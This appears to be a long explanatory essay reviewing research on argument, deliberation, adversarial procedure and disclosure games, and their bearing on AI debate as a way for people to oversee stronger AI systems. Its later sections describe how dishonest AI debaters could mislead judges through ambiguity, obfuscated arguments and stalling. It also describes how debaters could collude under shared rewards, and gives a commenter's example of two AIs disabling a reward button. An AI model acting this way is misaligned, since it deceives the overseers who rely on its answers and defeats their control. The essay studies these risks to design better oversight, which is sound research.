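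The students therefore have opposed roles for most of the exercise but share a goal throughout. In the Johnsons' version of debate, by contrast, a judge decides who presented best. In what they call concurrence-seeking, students avoid disagreement and quickly compromise.

In a meta-analysis by Johnson and colleagues, students in controversies scored higher on achievement than students in debates (by 0.40 standard deviations), students in concurrence-seeking groups (by 0.68) and students working alone (by 0.87). If scores follow a bell curve, the 0.40 advantage means that the average student in a controversy outscored about 66 per cent of the students in debates. The larger advantage over concurrence-seeking suggests that a debate is better than a discussion in which everyone avoids disagreement, although this comparison draws on different studies.

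It is hard to say how much of the advantage over debate comes from removing the contest. Students in a controversy also have to argue the other side and combine the two cases, which is good preparation for a test on both positions. A debate with these steps added might do as well. The method's developers also ran much of the research.

Johnson et al. compared controversy, debate and individual study among 72 sixth-graders. Controversy led to the most discussion of the material, the most active search for information and the most changes of mind, with debate in between and individual study last. These results indicate how engaged the students were, but engaged students can still reach wrong answers.

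Results for achievement vary too. In *Can conflict be constructive?*, Smith, Johnson and Johnson found that controversy beat both concurrence-seeking and individual study among 84 sixth-graders. But in their *Effects of controversy on learning in cooperative groups*, 36 engineering students discussed hazardous waste and energy production for five days each, and achievement was similar under controversy and concurrence-seeking. With only 18 students in each condition, an experiment would detect a true advantage of 0.68 standard deviations about half the time.

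More recent work has extended the method to organisations but often relies on weaker measures. In *Applying constructive controversy*, Vollmer, Gockel and Manser (2025) had 116 university students, in 29 teams, use the procedure to choose between two ways of managing working hours. The students reported learning from it, especially those who usually avoid conflict. These self-reports are weak evidence of what the students learned, and they offer even less support for the quality of their choices.

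Other researchers kept the format the same and changed only the instructions. In 2009, Felton, Garcia-Mila and Gilabert studied about a hundred seventh-graders near Tarragona, Spain, during eight science lessons on energy and climate change. They paired students who disagreed, and told some to persuade their partners (dispute) and others to reach consensus with them (deliberation). A control group studied the same material without discussing it. At the end, the students took a test on the content and wrote an essay recommending an energy plan.

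| Average final score out of 10 | Dispute | Deliberation | No discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content test | 5.3 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| Quality of argument in the essay | 2.9 | 4.5 | 1.9 |

Students who had deliberated did moderately better on the essay than students who had argued to persuade (r = 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The difference between the two groups on the content test could have been due to chance. Students who had argued to persuade did not do reliably better on either measure than students who had not argued at all.

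In *The Effect of Argumentative Task Goal on the Quality of Argumentative Discourse*, Garcia-Mila, Gilabert and colleagues analysed the conversations of 31 pairs arguing to persuade and 34 pairs seeking consensus. The consensus pairs scored higher on five of the six argument structures that contained a rebuttal, which is surprising because rebuttal seems better suited to persuasion. The 2009 experiment had 31 and 34 students in the same two conditions, so the two results may not be independent. Felton, Garcia-Mila and colleagues (2015) also found that students who argued to reach a conclusion integrated more of their partners' ideas than students who argued to defend one.

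Younger children in China showed a different pattern. Shi (2024), in *The effects of discourse goals on written arguments in elementary school students*, assigned eight classes of fourth-graders to persuasion, deliberation or ordinary lessons. The persuasion and deliberation groups argued by passing a sheet of paper back and forth, then wrote essays. Both kinds of dialogue made children more likely than the control group to consider the other side. But on the third of four topics, 37 per cent of the persuaders refuted an opposing argument, compared with 13 per cent of the deliberators. The deliberators more often mentioned an objection without answering it. The persuaders also used more of the evidence the researcher had supplied. Hardly any children in either group weighed the two sides or combined them.

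Shi suggests that children of this age have had far more practice at persuading than at deliberating. The scoring may also matter, because Felton and colleagues' essay question asked for the advantages and disadvantages of every energy source. That suits students who have been looking for common ground better than students who have been practising refutation. Shi also assigned whole classes to conditions, only three to persuasion and two to deliberation, so differences between teachers or classes could have affected the result. *Persuasion versus deliberation*, a companion study of the children's dialogues, reports distinct advantages for each goal.

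Two experiments that Shi reviews come closer to measuring accuracy. In one, trainee teachers argued while looking at graphs, some of which contradicted their views. Those seeking consensus were more likely to interpret the contradictory graphs correctly. In the other, 84 undergraduates discussed diffusion, the way particles spread through a liquid or gas, with a partner who followed a script. The partner raised the same objections in every conversation but worded them either combatively or collaboratively. A week later, students with the collaborative partner scored about 60 per cent on a test of understanding, and the others about 53 per cent. One reason may be that a third of the students with the combative partner left out some of their own ideas when presenting an answer, compared with an eighth of the others. Only the partner's manner differed between the two versions, so this result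 is evidence that hostility hinders understanding, but it doesn't show whether opposed roles or rewards do.

### How accurate groups become

Puzzles with a known solution provide better evidence that disagreement improves accuracy. In one by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while no letter behind the 4 could.

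David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that 9 per cent of students working alone solved this kind of problem, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six. If 9 per cent of people can solve it alone, a group of that size has only a 38 to 43 per cent chance of including at least one of them, so discussion must have helped some groups find an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

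The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain such results with their argumentative theory of reasoning. They propose that reasoning evolved for communication, so that speakers could give reasons to persuade others and listeners could check those reasons to avoid being misled. As Modgil notes, this would explain why people who reason alone look for support for what they already believe. In a group, the same habit can be useful because each person finds arguments for one view and the others look for flaws in those arguments.

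A 2016 experiment by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues supports the claim about listeners. Participants wrote arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, and the researchers later showed them one of their own arguments as if someone else had written it. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when it was wrong. People can evidently find flaws in an argument without a prize for doing so, if they think someone else wrote it.

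Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts good results from group reasoning only when the arguers share an interest in the truth. Members of the puzzle-solving groups disagreed, but they all wanted the right answer. Their success is therefore evidence that opposed views and mutual criticism help groups reason, but not that opposed rewards do.

When everyone agrees from the start, a group can appoint a devil's advocate. In 1986, David Schweiger and colleagues found that business students working on a case made better recommendations with a devil's advocate than by seeking consensus, although the consensus groups enjoyed the work more. But an appointed critic seems to be less effective than a real one. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking than any of three kinds of devil's advocate. In a related experiment, a devil's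 advocate led people to think of further reasons for their original view. This fits Stevens and Cohen's worry that a half-hearted opponent gives false reassurance. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2002 that real disagreement also did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their preferred choice.

Outside the laboratory, disagreement is less reliably helpful. In 2012, Frank de Wit and colleagues combined 116 studies of teams and found almost no overall relationship between how much teams disagreed about the task and how well they performed. Teams with more personal friction tended to perform worse. These studies mostly observed existing teams, and a team may disagree more because its work is going badly.

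### How accurate a judge becomes

A judge who oversees AI debaters needs to reach the right verdict. The debaters don't need to learn anything, since they already know more than the judge, and they don't need to agree at the end. None of the experiments described so far in this section measured the accuracy of a listener who took no part in the argument. Apart from studies of AI debate, most of the evidence on such listeners' accuracy comes from research on courts and experimental economics.

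In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker compared adversarial procedure, in which each party's lawyer collects and presents evidence, with inquisitorial procedure, in which a neutral official does. In one experiment, they gave some mock judges a reason to expect a particular verdict before the case began. This expectation influenced the judges less when two opposed advocates presented the facts than when one neutral person presented the same facts. In another experiment, law students investigated a case by buying pieces of evidence. When the first facts went against a client, students representing that client bought more evidence than neutral investigators did. But because of this extra searching, the facts the judge heard were more evenly balanced than the facts of the case really were.

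Thibaut and Walker's best-known result is that people in these experiments generally considered the adversarial procedure fairer. But fairness is different from accuracy, and in 1978 Thibaut and Walker recommended the adversarial procedure for conflicts of interest and control by a neutral party for disputes about what is true. In 1983, Neil Vidmar and Nancy Laird reported that witnesses who had all seen the same event gave accounts slanted toward the side that called them to testify, even though nobody had asked them to help that side.

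Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, measured accuracy directly. Participants solved mathematics problems with two answer choices, earning 50 cents for each right answer and losing 50 cents for each wrong one. Before each problem, the researchers chose two participants as experts and showed them the solution. One expert earned money if the remaining participants answered correctly, and the other earned money if they answered wrongly. Each expert then announced an answer, and the remaining participants had 60 seconds to decide without knowing which expert gained from their right answers.

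In the simplest version, the announcements were cheap talk, meaning they were free to make and the listeners couldn't check them. If each expert follows their incentives, the friendly one tells the truth and the hostile one lies. The listeners then always hear two different answers and learn nothing, so they should ignore both. Yet people who heard the experts did better than people who worked alone. The improvement came from the problems on which both experts told the truth, because listeners tended to believe experts who agreed. So competition helped to the extent that the hostile experts failed to act on their incentives. A debater trained to pursue its reward might act on its incentives more consistently, and listeners might then lose this benefit.

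Boudreau and McCubbins then tested penalties for lying and a threat of verification. These often made the experts more honest and the listeners more accurate, and within the range tested, small penalties could work as well as large ones. In another version, the experts could exchange reasons for their answers. They were no more honest and contradicted each other every time, but the listeners improved more than when the experts gave no reasons. This version is the most like AI debate. It suggests that a judge can benefit from two committed opponents if their reasons help the judge solve the problem, because a judge can follow a step in a calculation without trusting the person who points it out.

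The listeners in that experiment could also attempt the problems themselves, which a person overseeing a much stronger AI system may not be able to do. In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) found that testimony from competing experts was not enough by itself to bring unsophisticated listeners up to the level of sophisticated ones.

Both experiments leave open whether two rivals are better than a single adviser. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari tested this by having a decision-maker hear from either one adviser or two with conflicting interests. The advisers knew the facts and could misreport them at a cost. Adding a rival did not improve the decisions and left the advisers worse off. The two advisers reported privately, so neither could answer the other, which may be why adding the second helped so little.

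An experiment by Michael Block and colleagues in 2000 suggests that how useful a rival is also depends on what the rival knows. They compared simplified adversarial and inquisitorial procedures for bringing out hidden facts. The inquisitorial procedure did better when only one party knew about a damaging fact, while the adversarial procedure did better when the other party had some clue to it. Similarly, B could expose the fault in A's program if B knew what to ask about Tidy, but an opponent who didn't know A had used it might never ask.

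Neither Boudreau and McCubbins nor Albertazzi and colleagues compared two rival advisers with two partners who both earn money when the judge is right. That comparison would help separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of hearing a second adviser. Experimenters can pay advisers when the judge is right because they already know the answers to their problems. But someone overseeing an AI system often doesn't know the answer, and so has to base the rewards on the judge's verdict.

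## Why AI debate was designed as a zero-sum game

Giving AI debaters a shared reward is risky when the reward depends on a judge's verdict. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seemed honest, but warned that the two could then collude by making consistent statements that are all false. Zero-sum rewards give each debater a reason to expose the other's false statements, which a shared reward would not.

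Irving and colleagues also had a mathematical reason to prefer a contest. In theory, two perfect players with opposed rewards can lead a judge to the right answer even when the question is much too large for the judge to examine.

### How one line of play can settle a question

Suppose Alice opens a debate, Bob replies, and Alice answers him. Each of these three moves has two options, so the debate can end in eight ways, and the judge would name a winner for each.

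| Alice's opening | Bob's reply | If Alice answers "yes" | If Alice answers "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening 1 | Reply 1 | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| Opening 1 | Reply 2 | Bob wins | Alice wins |
| Opening 2 | Reply 1 | Alice wins | Alice wins |
| Opening 2 | Reply 2 | Bob wins | Bob wins |

Opening 2 loses if Bob chooses reply 2, but opening 1 wins against either reply if Alice then gives the right answer. So Alice has some opening after which, for every reply by Bob, some answer wins. This is a winning strategy in the same sense as in the logic games of Lorenzen and Hintikka, where one player chooses for "some" and the other for "every".

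If both play perfectly, Alice wins, and the judge has to assess only the ending they reached. The judge can ignore the other seven because Bob would have forced an ending in his favour if he could. With twenty moves instead of three, the judge would still assess only one ending out of more than a million.

The sorting dispute can take the same form. Suppose two AI debaters discuss whether deleting one line of A's program would make it sort every list of up to a thousand numbers. Alice says that it would:

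1. Alice names the line that calls Tidy, the routine that deletes repeated numbers.
2. Bob names a list on which the repaired program might fail, such as 2, 1, 2.
3. Alice supplies a record of the repaired program's run on that list, ending in 1, 2, 2.

The judge checks that the record follows the code and that the result is in order with no number missing. If Alice had named another line, Tidy would still have deleted the repeated number, and she could not have supplied a correct record. The judge looks at one deletion, one list and one record, although nobody could test every possible list.

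If the record is too long to read, the debaters can narrow the dispute. Alice states what the program's memory contains halfway through the run, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on the half he picks. Twenty rounds can reduce a million steps to one.

Irving and colleagues stated the general result in terms of complexity theory. Their judge is a procedure that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If somebody proposes an answer and the judge only has to check it, the judge can answer the questions in NP, a class that most researchers believe is larger. Each further move adds another "for every" or "there is" to the questions that debate can settle. When the number of moves can also grow polynomially, debate with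 perfect play can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes is one of their examples. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half, and her figures have to add up to 26. If she correctly gives 15 for the numbers up to 50, she must claim 11 for the rest, which contain only 10. Bob picks that half, Alice divides it again, and after at most seven divisions she is making a false claim about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether one number is prime.

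Irving and colleagues presented the theorem as an analogy, since they did not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem shows that training can reward answers the judge could not check alone, but it assumes that both players play optimally.

### What has to be true for honesty to win

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might hold for some questions and judges but not others. It clearly holds in the three-move debate about Tidy, because a single list is enough to refute a false repair. It could fail if the refutation were much longer than the lie, or if the judge found the lie more natural.

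The judge must also decide the last, smallest disagreement correctly. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so a debater could lose by relying on a true premise that the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues thought that judges above some threshold of competence would be good enough, but did not know whether people were above it. The judge also has to follow the unusual rule that one refuted point can lose the debate. In an ordinary discussion, Alice could drop a bad argument and try another. If she could do that here, Bob would have to answer everything she might say, and the debate would no longer be short.

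The debaters need to be about equally capable, since a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob could not refute. Using two copies of one model ensures this. Finally, training has to find the honest equilibrium and stay there. Irving and colleagues described a cycle that might prevent this. Both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to refute lies because they no longer meet any, then one starts lying again and wins.

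Their one experiment with AI players tested only part of this. The judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when it saw six random pixels. When the players chose the six pixels, it was right 88.9 per cent of the time if the dishonest player had to name a digit in advance, but only 74.4 per cent if any wrong guess counted as that player's win. Being held to a claim, as speakers are by commitment stores in dialogue theory, made it harder for the dishonest player to win. But the players could not lie about the pixels themselves, so the experiment tested selective evidence rather than false statements.

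### Why a shared penalty can silence a critic

Many changes that would improve a discussion between people could weaken AI debate. In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, Kovařík (2020) considered penalising both debaters when a debate is inconclusive and rewarding both when both propose good answers. He argued that if debaters' rewards are not fully opposed, the debaters are likely to weigh exposing a flaw against preserving their combined reward.

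In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw in the other debater's proposal, but the flaw is hard to explain. Pointing it out has a 10 per cent chance of confusing the judge. If the judge is not confused, it raises the debater's chance of winning by five percentage points. Suppose that a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and the debater would win half the time by staying silent.

| What happens if the judge is confused | Value of pointing out the flaw | Value of silence |
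|---|---|---|
| The debaters draw and get half each | 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545 | 0.50 |
| Both lose | 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.495 | 0.50 |

The debater points out the flaw if an unclear debate counts as a draw, but says nothing if both debaters are penalized, so the supervisor may act on a proposal with a fatal flaw. The penalty encourages clear debates, as intended, but does so by discouraging an objection that is hard to make clearly.

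Under the shared penalty, pointing out a flaw is worthwhile if it raises the debater's chance of winning above about 55.6 per cent, because 0.9 × 0.556 is roughly 0.5. A debater would still point out an obvious flaw, but subtle flaws, which the judge is least likely to notice without help, are the most likely to go unmentioned.

Zero-sum rewards have their own drawback, however. A debater with only a 30 per cent chance of winning would gain by confusing the judge, since a draw is worth 0.5. The shared penalty removes this incentive. Irving and colleagues noticed a similar problem when debates can only be won or lost: a debater who is behind has reason to take risks, including lying. They suggested that the judge could give one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the other its negative. This keeps the game zero-sum and discourages a desperate move if it usually worsens the score.

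Kovařík limited his conclusion to debates meant to help a person check whether an AI system's answer is safe. Penalising both debaters for confusing people might make sense in a debate with another purpose. Opposed rewards also don't guarantee opposed goals. A commenter on his post pointed out that one AI system might learn to want a finger on the reward button while the other learned to want no current to flow through the button. They could cooperate by disconnecting the button and putting a finger on it. Kovařík replied that this is a problem for any advanced AI system, with or without debate, and that using copies of one system would remove most such cases.

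### What rivals disclose when evidence can be checked

In economics, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studied a related case, in which people trying to influence a decision can withhold evidence but, unlike in cheap talk, cannot forge it. Suppose A has run ten tests on the sorting program and can show a buyer any of the results. A buyer who knows A ran ten tests can treat every missing result as a failure. A then gains by showing all the successes, and the buyer learns all ten results without hearing from a rival.

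A less sophisticated buyer, or one who doesn't know how many tests A ran, may be impressed by seven successes and never ask about the other three. But if a rival, B, also has the results and gains when the sale falls through, B will show the buyer the three failures. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can protect such a decision-maker if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, but that competition alone is not generally enough.

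In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, the condition for full disclosure is that some party wants the facts known, whatever they are. Zero-sum rewards meet this condition. If a judge gives A's claim a 70 per cent chance of being true, and learning all the facts would lower this to 40 per cent, B wants them known. If learning them would raise it to 90 per cent, A does. Without zero-sum rewards, both parties might prefer to keep the judge at 70 per cent, for example if they both profit from a sale.

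Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition can protect an unsophisticated decision-maker when the parties are trying to promote the decision-maker's welfare. Full disclosure can therefore come from either opposed interests or goodwill. Opposed interests are easier to build into AI debaters, because a designer can write a formula for opposed rewards but doesn't have one for goodwill.

The result also depends on disclosure requiring few resources. In Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, a party that must use resources to disclose evidence may disclose less when it expects others to provide information, so an additional party can leave the decision-maker worse off. In AI debate, these resources may be turns or a limited number of words.

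The parties in these models already have the evidence, but debaters often have to look for it. In "Advocates" (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked why an organisation would hire one person to argue for a proposal and another to argue against it, instead of having one person investigate both sides. They assumed that pay can depend only on the decision, just as a debater's reward depends only on the verdict. A single investigator who finds strong evidence for the proposal then has little reason to search for evidence against it. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out, and the decision, and therefore the pay, is the same as if neither had found anything. Two advocates each have a reason to search, because each is paid when the decision goes their way.

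Dewatripont and Tirole's argument helps explain why the law students in Thibaut and Walker's experiment bought more evidence when the first facts went against their client. But an advocate who finds evidence for the other side has a reason to hide it, so the argument is strongest where the opposing advocate is likely to find the same evidence independently.

### When an honest debater can't win in time

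Debaters can mislead a judge without saying anything false. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied a zero-sum game in which debaters reveal only true facts, on the assumption that the judge would catch and punish lies. Each debater reveals one fact per turn for a limited number of turns. The judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores that the debaters may have chosen it strategically. A debater scores well if the judge's final estimate is close to that debater's answer and far from the other's.

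If each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact, both do best by giving the true answer. With even one turn too few, that may no longer be so. Suppose that a program works only if ten components are sound, that all ten are, and that the judge initially gives each an even chance of being sound. Ten turns each would be enough for an honest debater to show that the program works. With five turns each, the honest debater can show that only five components are sound, while the other debater talks about something irrelevant. The judge still doesn't know whether the remaining five are sound, and so gives the program a (1/2)⁵ chance of working, or about 3 per cent.

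Kovařík and Carey describe two other difficult cases. If the answer depends on whether an odd number of switches are on, a judge who thinks each switch is equally likely to be on or off stays at 50 per cent until the last one is revealed. If the judge expects switches to be off, each newly revealed "on" switch reverses the judge's opinion, and the last debater to speak has a great advantage. A debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The honest debater must then use a turn to reveal the solution, and the judge may run out of patience before hearing the main argument.

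Debate does better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence. Their effects then add up to the same total in any order, so each debater presents the strongest evidence for its side, and there is only one equilibrium answer. Changing the speaking order can also reveal a failing debate. If swapping the order changes the judge's final estimate from 0.3 to 0.7, at least one estimate must be wrong by 0.2 or more.

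Irving and colleagues' debates were short because debaters could commit to general claims, but debaters in this model can only list facts. If the honest debater could claim that all ten components are sound, the other would have to name one that isn't, and would fail. Kovařík and Carey themselves thought such commitments were critical to the success of debate, but a commitment only helps if the debater who has to name the flaw can find it.

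### Flaws that neither debater can find

In Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020), people debated difficult physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. Dishonest debaters found several ways to escape refutation, including the use of ambiguous phrases. In the sorting dispute, Alice might argue that Tidy leaves a list "essentially unchanged", and that sorting an essentially unchanged list gives the right result. If Bob challenges her first claim, she says the phrase means keeping the same distinct numbers. If he challenges her second, she says it means keeping every number, including repeats.

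Barnes and Christiano's remedy was cross-examination, in which Bob puts the question to a copy of Alice that doesn't know which claim he will challenge. The copy has to choose a meaning, and either choice makes one of her claims false. If the copy's answer differs from what Alice says later, Bob can show the judge the contradiction. Developers can easily arrange this with AI debaters by running the same model again without the later part of the conversation. In theory, cross-examination also extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose supporting arguments are exponentially long.

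Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for another trick, the obfuscated argument. It has so many steps that neither debater can tell which one is wrong, although both know the conclusion is false.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime, and argues as follows:

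1. It has no factor below some number X, apart from 1.
2. It has no factor from X upwards, apart from itself.

Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without knowing something about where the factors are. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he picked in two and he has to guess again. He will almost certainly end up disputing a range that contains no factor. Halving exposed Alice's false count of primes because Bob could count the primes in each half himself.

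An honest argument can look much the same to the judge. Bob could present a long and correct proof that the number isn't prime, and Alice could reply that it contains a mistake she can't locate. Any step the judge checks in Bob's proof will be correct, and so will almost any step in Alice's. Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge could learn to distrust this particular example, since finding factors is known to be hard. The physics arguments were more worrying because they had no similar feature that a judge could learn to recognize.

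In their simple recipe for an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater picks a relevant claim that is about 50 per cent likely to be true if the debater's answer is wrong, argues for it, and uses it to support the answer. After many repetitions, the argument probably contains several false claims that nobody has noticed, and these can support almost any conclusion.

This makes the PSPACE theorem much less reassuring, because its debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always find the flaw. With realistic debaters, Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge could trust an argument only if checking steps at random would probably reveal any flaw. The argument would have to be short, or robust enough to remain correct unless many of its steps were wrong. Opposed rewards don't help, since Bob already wants to find the flaw.

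### Writing out the whole argument

Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind and several colleagues have since designed protocols for debaters with limited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposed that Alice write out her whole argument in steps a person could check. Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. With cross-examination, the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

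Alice has to supply all the details at the start, so she can't hide a flaw by leaving some for later. Bob can go through the argument step by step, which takes little more work than constructing it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win this way even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

They extended the method to questions on which people disagree. In one example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to exclude those with clear flaws. Alice might estimate that three-quarters of people would see such a flaw in a particular study. If Bob disputes this, a sample of people read the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to her estimate. The number of people needed depends on how much small errors in such estimates can change the final answer. The honest side wins with a probability of at least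 60 per cent, and a supervisor can raise this by repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome.

The guarantee covers only questions for which Alice can produce a complete argument that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this is a severe restriction. An AI system may reach a conclusion quickly using concepts that people don't have, while the version that people could check is too long for any system to write. Letting the debaters write out only the disputed part would solve the length problem, but it would also let Alice obfuscate again.

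### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) changed Bob's role in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They first published the protocol in 2025 and corrected an error in its main theorem in July 2026. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. She earns more the further his estimate is from the truth, provided she has the direction right. The judge assesses only the last claim.

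Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. One subclaim is false, but neither debater knows which. In the original kind of debate, Bob would have to pick the false one. Here he can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This gives each subclaim a probability of 90 per cent and the whole claim a probability of zero. If Alice picks a subclaim, it is probably true, so Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low and she earns little. If she divides that subclaim into ten again and still doesn't know where any flaw is, his next error will usually be about one point. Alice could earn a large reward only by finding a serious error in Bob's estimates, and she knows no more than he does.

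However, Bob can also give low probabilities to the parts of a sound argument. To win, an honest Alice needs a stable argument, meaning one where small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. The number ρ (rho) measures this stability. If each subclaim has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ per cent chance of being wrong.

- If a claim requires all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because any one of ten small errors could overturn it.
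- If a claim requires most studies to support it, and two-thirds do, ρ is about 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong.

When reviewing a large program, Bob may be unable to find a bug but able to tell where bugs are likely. Alice could then provide enough overlapping tests that her case for the program does not depend on any one of them. If her only argument is delicate, the protocol rejects it even if it is correct, because neither Bob nor the judge can tell it from an obfuscated one.

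The theorem guarantees that an honest Alice earns at least a known minimum, whatever Bob does, if she has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it. It also shows that a dishonest Alice cannot do well on average, even with an unstable or obfuscated argument, if Bob chooses his strategy after hers and does somewhat more computing. His extra work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each division. For ten subclaims, the bound on that work includes a factor of about a billion, so Alice has to divide each claim into only a few subclaims.

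Because the result about dishonest provers is an average over questions, Alice may still get away with some false answers. The order of choosing also matters, because one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it, which game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. In practice, Alice and Bob learn at the same time, and Bob's best strategy may change whenever Alice changes hers.

### Making honesty the best strategy against anyone

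A later protocol removes both of these limitations. In Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the other does. The guarantee also holds for each question separately. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question, divides her answer into subclaims and says which are true.
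2. Bob calculates ρ for this division. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using odds that he calculates from the structure of her argument.
4. They repeat these steps on that subclaim until they reach one that the judge can assess. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her about it.

Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 published studies support a conclusion, and that a majority would be enough. If most of the 99 studies do not support it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking one of these at random. If she had claimed only 50 supporting studies, a single mistake could have reversed the majority, and his chance might have been as low as one in fifty. Bob could have objected that this way of dividing the claim was too sensitive to a single mistake.

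If ρ is 4 and there are three levels of division, each run of the debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/4³, or 1/64. An honest Alice who has a suitable argument never loses a run, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer. About 293 runs, each ending in one human judgement, would catch a false answer 99 per cent of the time. Checking everything would take 99³ judgements, or nearly a million. In general, the protocol needs about ρᵈ log n runs, where d is the number of levels and n is the length of the question. If an argument needs all 99 subclaims to be true at every level, ρ is 99 and the method saves no judgements.

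Li and colleagues expect a dominant strategy to be easier to train than a Stackelberg equilibrium, since neither debater has to keep adapting to the other. They also proved that if the only way to learn whether a basic claim is true is to ask for a judgement of it, no protocol can use substantially fewer than about ρᵈ checks. For this proof they assumed that Bob is honest and helps the judge, and treated the two as a single checker, so the limit also applies when the critic is cooperative.

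Bob hardly needs to be a rival in this protocol. He doesn't have to know which subclaims are false, and his honest strategy is a calculation followed by a random choice. A trusted program could do this for small enough divisions. Alice still has to lose something when the judge catches her, but catching her no longer depends on another debater wanting to win.

The four guarantees apply to different debaters and different questions:

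| Protocol | Computing power | What the guarantee covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (Irving and colleagues) | Unlimited for both debaters | Every PSPACE question, if both play perfectly | Debaters must be able to find any flaw |
| Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023) | Limited for the honest debater, unlimited for the liar | Questions with a complete argument that people could check | Alice must write out the whole argument |
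| Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2026) | Limited for both, with more for the estimator | Questions with a stable argument, on average | Bob's work grows steeply with the number of subclaims |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | Limited for both | Each question with a stable argument | About ρᵈ log n runs |

All four protocols assume that the judge is right about the simplest claims. The doubly-efficient debate paper allows for judges who disagree with one another, but leaves open what happens when judges answer some questions wrongly. If most people would misread a study in the same way, an honest debater could follow any of these protocols perfectly and still lose.

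## AI debaters told to compete, agree or help the judge

The protocols in the previous section all end with a claim that the judge can check. If the judge can't check what the debaters say, and they lose nothing by saying it, their messages are cheap talk. Economists have worked out when such messages carry information, and some AI researchers have used this theory to argue that debaters should collaborate instead of competing.

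### When talk is cheap

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe a company, Rayco, that wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs. Rayco does best if she takes the demanding job when her ability is high and the undemanding one when it is low. Sally knows her ability, while Rayco thinks high and low are equally likely. Each cell below gives Sally's payoff, then Rayco's.

| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
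|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low, if the demanding job would be too stressful for her | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Low, if she wants the demanding job anyway | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

If a low-ability Sally would find the demanding job too stressful, she has no reason to lie. She tells Rayco her ability, Rayco believes her, and both get what they want. But if the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

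Rayco may then ignore whatever Sally says and give her the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one. Sally then loses nothing by talking at random, and if she does, Rayco can learn nothing by listening. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium.

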